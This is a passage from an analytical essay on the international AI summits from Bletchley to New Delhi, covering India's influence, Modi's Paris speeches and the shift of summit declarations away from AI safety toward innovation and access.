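The signatories also left out the first International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the Paris summit. The Bletchley countries had agreed to support this study, led by Yoshua Bengio. As the Atlantic Council points out, the report found too little evidence that investment in infrastructure and AI training programmes works in low- and middle-income countries. That finding bears directly on the Paris Statement's call to help developing countries.

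Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "a wasted opportunity". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accuses the summit of turning to "boosterism" and finds that it exposed deep divisions over AI governance. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that had run a consultation before the summit, called the energy observatory an important step and the public interest platform "promising", but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

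Kate Crawford, an AI researcher quoted in Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit*, saw a wider split between people who wanted expansion with "no guardrails" and a camp that supported labour, sustainability, shared data and safety. On this view, France and India did not have to choose between safety and the public interest.

According to Transformer, Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. This was a poor answer from the organiser of a summit whose co-chairs had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm.

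The organisers made a better case in the press kit, where they called safety and security "central to trust" and argued that Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus, so the next task was to develop practical tools and common standards. They planned to review companies' safety commitments and run a cybersecurity exercise with 250 to 300 specialists. They also wanted leaders to be able to discuss disinformation, intellectual property and market concentration as well as security. These are good reasons for a broader summit, but they do not explain why the leaders dropped the work on thresholds.

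### The India–France declaration on AI

Modi and Macron signed a separate declaration on AI during the visit. According to the Lokmat Times, they recalled their commitment to safe, secure and trustworthy AI that would speed up progress on the UN's development goals, and their calls for international cooperation on building AI capacity. They also stressed respect for human rights and international law, particularly the UN Charter.

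NewsDrum's *India, France seek to ensure standards governing AI use reflect democratic values* adds that the declaration covers intellectual property, privacy and the use of personal data. The two governments said they shared the aim of an "efficient and inclusive governance framework" and wanted to build on the summit. The declaration differs most clearly from the Paris Statement in its concern for democratic values, since the Statement mentions human rights but never democracy.

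Indian and French officials also worked together outside the summit's own groups. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, records that Singh co-chaired a discussion with Marc Lamy, France's consul general in Bengaluru, where participants talked about the need for governance that could adapt as AI developed.

### What India shaped and what it only endorsed

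India's influence is clearest in Singh's statement with Verdier and Modi's declaration with Macron. Only two parties had to agree on each text, so neither is likely to contain much that India disliked. It is harder to tell which ideas were originally Indian. Public infrastructure, support for many languages and wider access to AI were Indian themes, but the French organisers also wanted to protect linguistic diversity and give developing countries independent access to the technology.

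India may have influenced the Paris Statement too. As co-chair it presumably saw the drafts early and could have objected to them. The EU's records show when its members discussed the text, but there is no comparable record of Indian comments or amendments. The passages on developing countries suited India, but India did not necessarily propose them, since Brazil, Kenya and many other signatories had the same interest in them.

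The move away from safety looks like a French decision that India accepted. Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, by a member of the steering committee, says the French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier summits. The shift fitted the priorities India had set out in GPAI, and there is no public sign that India's representatives tried to stop it.

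## Modi's Paris speeches and the choice of India as next host

Modi spoke twice at the Grand Palais on 11 February, first to open the leaders' plenary and again at the end. India's Prime Minister's Office published both speeches. The opening address covers at least eight subjects in well under a thousand words, so most get only a few sentences.

### The opening address

Modi began by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language but, if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data. The example shows how bias can arise unintentionally, but it gives less support to the remedy he proposed later, "quality data sets, free from biases". About nine in ten people are right-handed, so even a representative set of pictures would mostly show right-handed writers. The model's fault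 is that it draws the more common case when the user has asked for the exception. Modi did not apply the point to India, where the obvious example is the many languages with little digital text.

He then called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards", because AI was developing and spreading so fast and countries depended on each other so deeply. He added that governance also meant promoting innovation and ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. Access matters because rules on AI do little for a country that cannot afford to use it, but this broad definition gives no guidance when the aims conflict, for example when safety tests delay a useful product. Rajeev Chandrasekhar had taken a side on that conflict at Bletchley by complaining that innovation had got ahead of regulation. Modi mentioned regulations only once, as a merit of India's digital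 infrastructure.

Modi said the Global South was short of computing power, talent, data and money. He proposed pooling resources and talent, developing open-source systems and rooting the technology in "local ecosystems". He said India would share its "experience and expertise". He did not offer other countries money or computing power, or ask rich governments and companies for any, although these shortages are expensive to fix.

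Modi argued that open-source systems "enhance trust and transparency". Outsiders can inspect an open model, adapt it to their own language and run it without the developer's permission, which is an advantage for a poorer country, though it still needs chips to run the model. But the developer cannot recall an open model or stop users from removing its safeguards, and India had twice signed texts that warned about misuse. Modi named cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes as concerns but did not mention that open models could make them worse.

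Modi argued from history that technology changes the nature of work and creates new kinds of jobs rather than eliminating work, so countries need to invest in training. Vice-President JD Vance endorsed this view, according to Odisha Bytes. The historical record gives Modi some support on the total number of jobs, but it is less reassuring for workers who lose theirs, and he did not discuss who would support them. He had also just called AI "very different from other technology milestones in human history". If that is right, earlier technologies are a weaker guide to how AI will affect work.

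Modi accepted that AI uses a lot of energy and said it would need green power. He cited the International Solar Alliance, a joint initiative of India and France, and argued that models should also be smaller and need less data. He noted that the human brain writes poetry and designs spaceships on less power than most lightbulbs use. Smaller models would suit a country with few advanced chips. But he set no target and did not mention water, a serious problem for India. Singh and colleagues cite projections that Indian data centre capacity will grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, and that the centres' yearly water use will rise from 150 billion to 358 billion litres.

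India's digital public infrastructure was Modi's main evidence that other countries could learn from India. He said India had built it on an open network, at very low cost, for more than 1.4 billion people. He also praised the country's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council explains that it proposed "consent managers", institutions that let individuals control who can use their data.

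India's digital infrastructure shows that a developing country can run digital services for a very large population. It is less certain that AI can work the same way. A payment system does one well-defined job and each new user costs little, whereas AI models need expensive chips, become outdated quickly and have too many uses for a single standard to cover. Modi called the approach behind this infrastructure the foundation of India's national AI mission, but did not explain how one leads to the other.

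Modi's claims about India's own technology were partly promises. He said India was building a large language model suited to its diversity and giving start-ups and researchers affordable computing power through a partnership with private companies. He also said India "leads in AI adoption", but gave no figures. Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records the IT minister's later statement that India had launched 12 foundation models against a target of two, and had 38,000 GPUs instead of the planned 10,000.

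Modi left the fear of superhuman machines until the end and dealt with it in two sentences. He said that some people worried about machines surpassing human intelligence, but that only humans held the key to their collective future. This is a reasonable call to responsibility but a weak answer to the worry, because it assumes that humans will stay in control of systems more capable than themselves, which is what worried people doubt. In Seoul, India had endorsed a description of how a model might escape human oversight, but Modi did not refer to it.

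### The closing address

Modi's closing address was a few sentences long. According to the Prime Minister's Office of India, he welcomed the decision to set up an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI", congratulated Macron on both and promised India's "full support".

The foundation is presumably Current AI. S. Krishnan of MeitY also said in Paris that India had supported its establishment, and the Atlantic Council includes India among the countries whose public or private bodies were backing it. The support was probably political rather than financial. India's part in the second initiative, the Sustainable AI Coalition, is clearer. Krishnan said that India had joined it, and the coalition's *Public consultation for the Indian AI Impact Summit 2026* calls India a founding supporter.

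Modi also wanted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to become "truly global" and pay more attention to the Global South's needs. But India, as GPAI's chair, had hosted the July 2024 meeting that kept a rule letting any existing member block a new one, and Modi did not propose changing that rule.

He ended with the offer. To build on the summit's momentum, he said, India "would be happy to host the next Summit".

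### From offer to decision

Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would be the next host, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). In its account of 11 February, the Embassy of India in Paris (2025) wrote that Modi announced India "will be hosting" the summit, which is firmer than what he said. In the joint statement by India and France the next day, France "welcomed India's hosting of the next AI Summit", according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. However, Ray wrote in an Atlantic Council article published on 13 February that nobody had announced the next host.

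The confirmation came within hours, which suggests that the two governments had agreed beforehand. The Paris Statement from the AI Action Summit lists no coming event in India, which is some evidence against an earlier agreement. That evidence is weak because the text was almost final a week before the summit, and France may have wanted to leave the announcement to Modi.

South Korea and France had more notice than India. Britain announced at Bletchley that South Korea would co-host the second summit and that France would hold the next full one. Nobody had announced a host for the fourth before the Paris summit, and Velasco wrote in *The AI Summit Series* that there were no public plans for the series after Paris. There was a real chance that the summits would stop.

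There is no public sign that another country wanted to host the fourth summit. Switzerland expressed interest in June 2025, but in hosting the 2027 summit. MLex's *Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit* (2025) reports that Swiss officials were asking their Indian counterparts about the procedure for an official announcement, so the steps were not obvious even to a willing host. The Swiss government later said the final decision would be made at the Delhi summit, where the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host next. India and Switzerland each volunteered, and the host at the time helped make the choice official.

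India co-chaired one summit and then hosted the next, which may have become a pattern. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the following one in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026).

### Why the summit moved to 2026

Krishnan told reporters in Paris that India would host the summit "later this year". Odisha Bytes attributes the same timing to Modi, but the official text of his speech gives no date.

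The plan had changed by 6 June 2025, when the government opened a public consultation. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) calls the event the AI Impact Summit 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told parliament on 30 July that the summit would be held in February (Lokmat Times, *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, 2025). In September he gave the dates as 19 and 20 February (ETV Bharat, *New Delhi To Host India-AI Impact Summit In February 2026*, 2025). By December the event had grown to five days, from 16 to 20 February (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

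The most likely reason for the delay is that India needed more time, though none of these announcements explains it. France's governance group had met for seven months before the Paris summit, and India was only starting to ask the public about themes in June. A February date also kept the summits a year apart. Guests' convenience seems to have mattered less. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that the dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

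### India's account of the series

After Paris, India and France held a joint event at UN headquarters on 16 December 2025, where India's junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, described the summits as a steady progression. The text of his remarks is in *A Curtain Raiser to the AI Impact Summit* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). He said governments came together at Bletchley over "the systemic risks of advanced AI systems", which was "a necessary starting point". In his account, Seoul added ethics and inclusion, Paris focused on how to put principles into practice, and New Delhi would concentrate on results.

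Prasada's description of how the agenda broadened is fair, but it makes the change sound like natural progress. He did not mention that the Seoul ministers had described loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley signatories, that their plan for risk thresholds had lapsed in Paris, or that the United States and Britain had refused to sign there. His account treats safety as a stage that governments had completed, although they had not finished the work.

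Prasada made a stronger case for holding a summit in the Global South. He said most future users of AI would live in emerging and developing economies, so their needs had to shape the technology. "Capacity cannot be imported; it must be built locally," he said. He also said that success could no longer mean the number of declarations governments signed. Two months later, in New Delhi, Vaishnaw told reporters that the declaration already had over 70 signatories and would exceed the previous summit's 60.

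### What carried over to New Delhi

Much of Modi's Paris agenda, including training, energy efficiency and access to computing power and data, reappeared in the seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras". Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) lists them as human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, democratising AI resources and social good.

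The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each group. It does not contain the words "safety" or "safe", and the section from the safe and trusted group is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that this group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools, which appears in the declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons". The signatories recognise that security is important and endorse "industry-led voluntary measures", but do not describe any catastrophic risk.

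The change of wording went further than the organisers' own remarks. Abhishek Singh, who co-chaired the governance group in Paris and was now a lead organiser, said before the summit that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". He also argued that "conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that the worst had not happened in the past two years, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that models will be safe as they become more capable.

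The declaration also omits some of Modi's own themes, including bias, disinformation, deepfakes and digital public infrastructure. More surprisingly, it never uses the phrases "Global South" or "developing countries". Its section on resources refers instead to "enabling all countries" to develop and use AI. The Paris Statement was more direct about the need to help developing countries. The closest match to Modi's example of the left-handed writer was a separate voluntary commitment by 13 AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

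The final list has 92 endorsements, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier totals were lower because countries continued to join. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, the total on 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 for 24 February. Singh and colleagues count the two organisations twice by giving the total as 92 countries plus both organisations.

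The list includes 26 of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Turkey. India had been the only South Asian signatory at Bletchley and in Paris, but this time Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka joined it. Twelve African countries signed, up from seven in Paris.

The United States and Britain signed the Delhi declaration too. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington could accept cooperation that was voluntary and non-binding, even though its delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in his Delhi speech. The text fits that explanation very well, since it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and promises to respect national sovereignty. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because it had complained that the Paris text was too vague about governance, and the Delhi declaration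 is vaguer still. The declaration's section on security may have helped persuade Britain, or Britain may not have wanted to refuse again once the Americans had agreed.

### Was India setting the agenda?

Sinha (2025), in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, calls Modi's opening address "extremely generic" and argues that the turn from safety to innovation suited India. Sinha writes that the government takes a relaxed approach to regulating AI, even in healthcare and facial recognition, and that as host it could talk about investment and access while avoiding scrutiny. Sinha also sees such meetings as prestige projects for Modi that showcase India's digital public infrastructure.

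Much of the speech can fairly be called "generic", since it announces no new policy, but even generic demands can matter when Modi is about to choose the next summit's agenda. After Paris, Ray called countries of the Global South "architects" of the AI order. She later gave a more urgent motive than prestige for India's emphasis on impact, quoting Krishnan's view that AI was probably the last chance for these countries to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". She still considered safety necessary, giving the example of an AI farming adviser that is accurate on average but confidently wrong in an extreme season, which could ruin a smallholder.

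Singh and colleagues go further than Ray, concluding that India showed that a country of the Global South can "set the terms of a major multilateral technology conversation". Their institution, Carnegie India, was a partner of one of the summit's working groups, so they were not entirely outside observers. Alanoca and Okolo are more critical. They welcome the summit's openness and less Western-centred agenda, but object that the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions while technology executives took part. In their view, the New Delhi summit continued the shift that France had begun in Paris, away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions.

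India set the topics in New Delhi, and Sinha had correctly predicted which ones it would favour. The signatures do not establish that India also set the terms, since governments gave up almost nothing by signing. A better test is support for the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the voluntary framework on access that comes closest to Modi's call in Paris for pooled resources. The declaration's signatories only "take note" of the charter. By Singh and colleagues' count, 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself.
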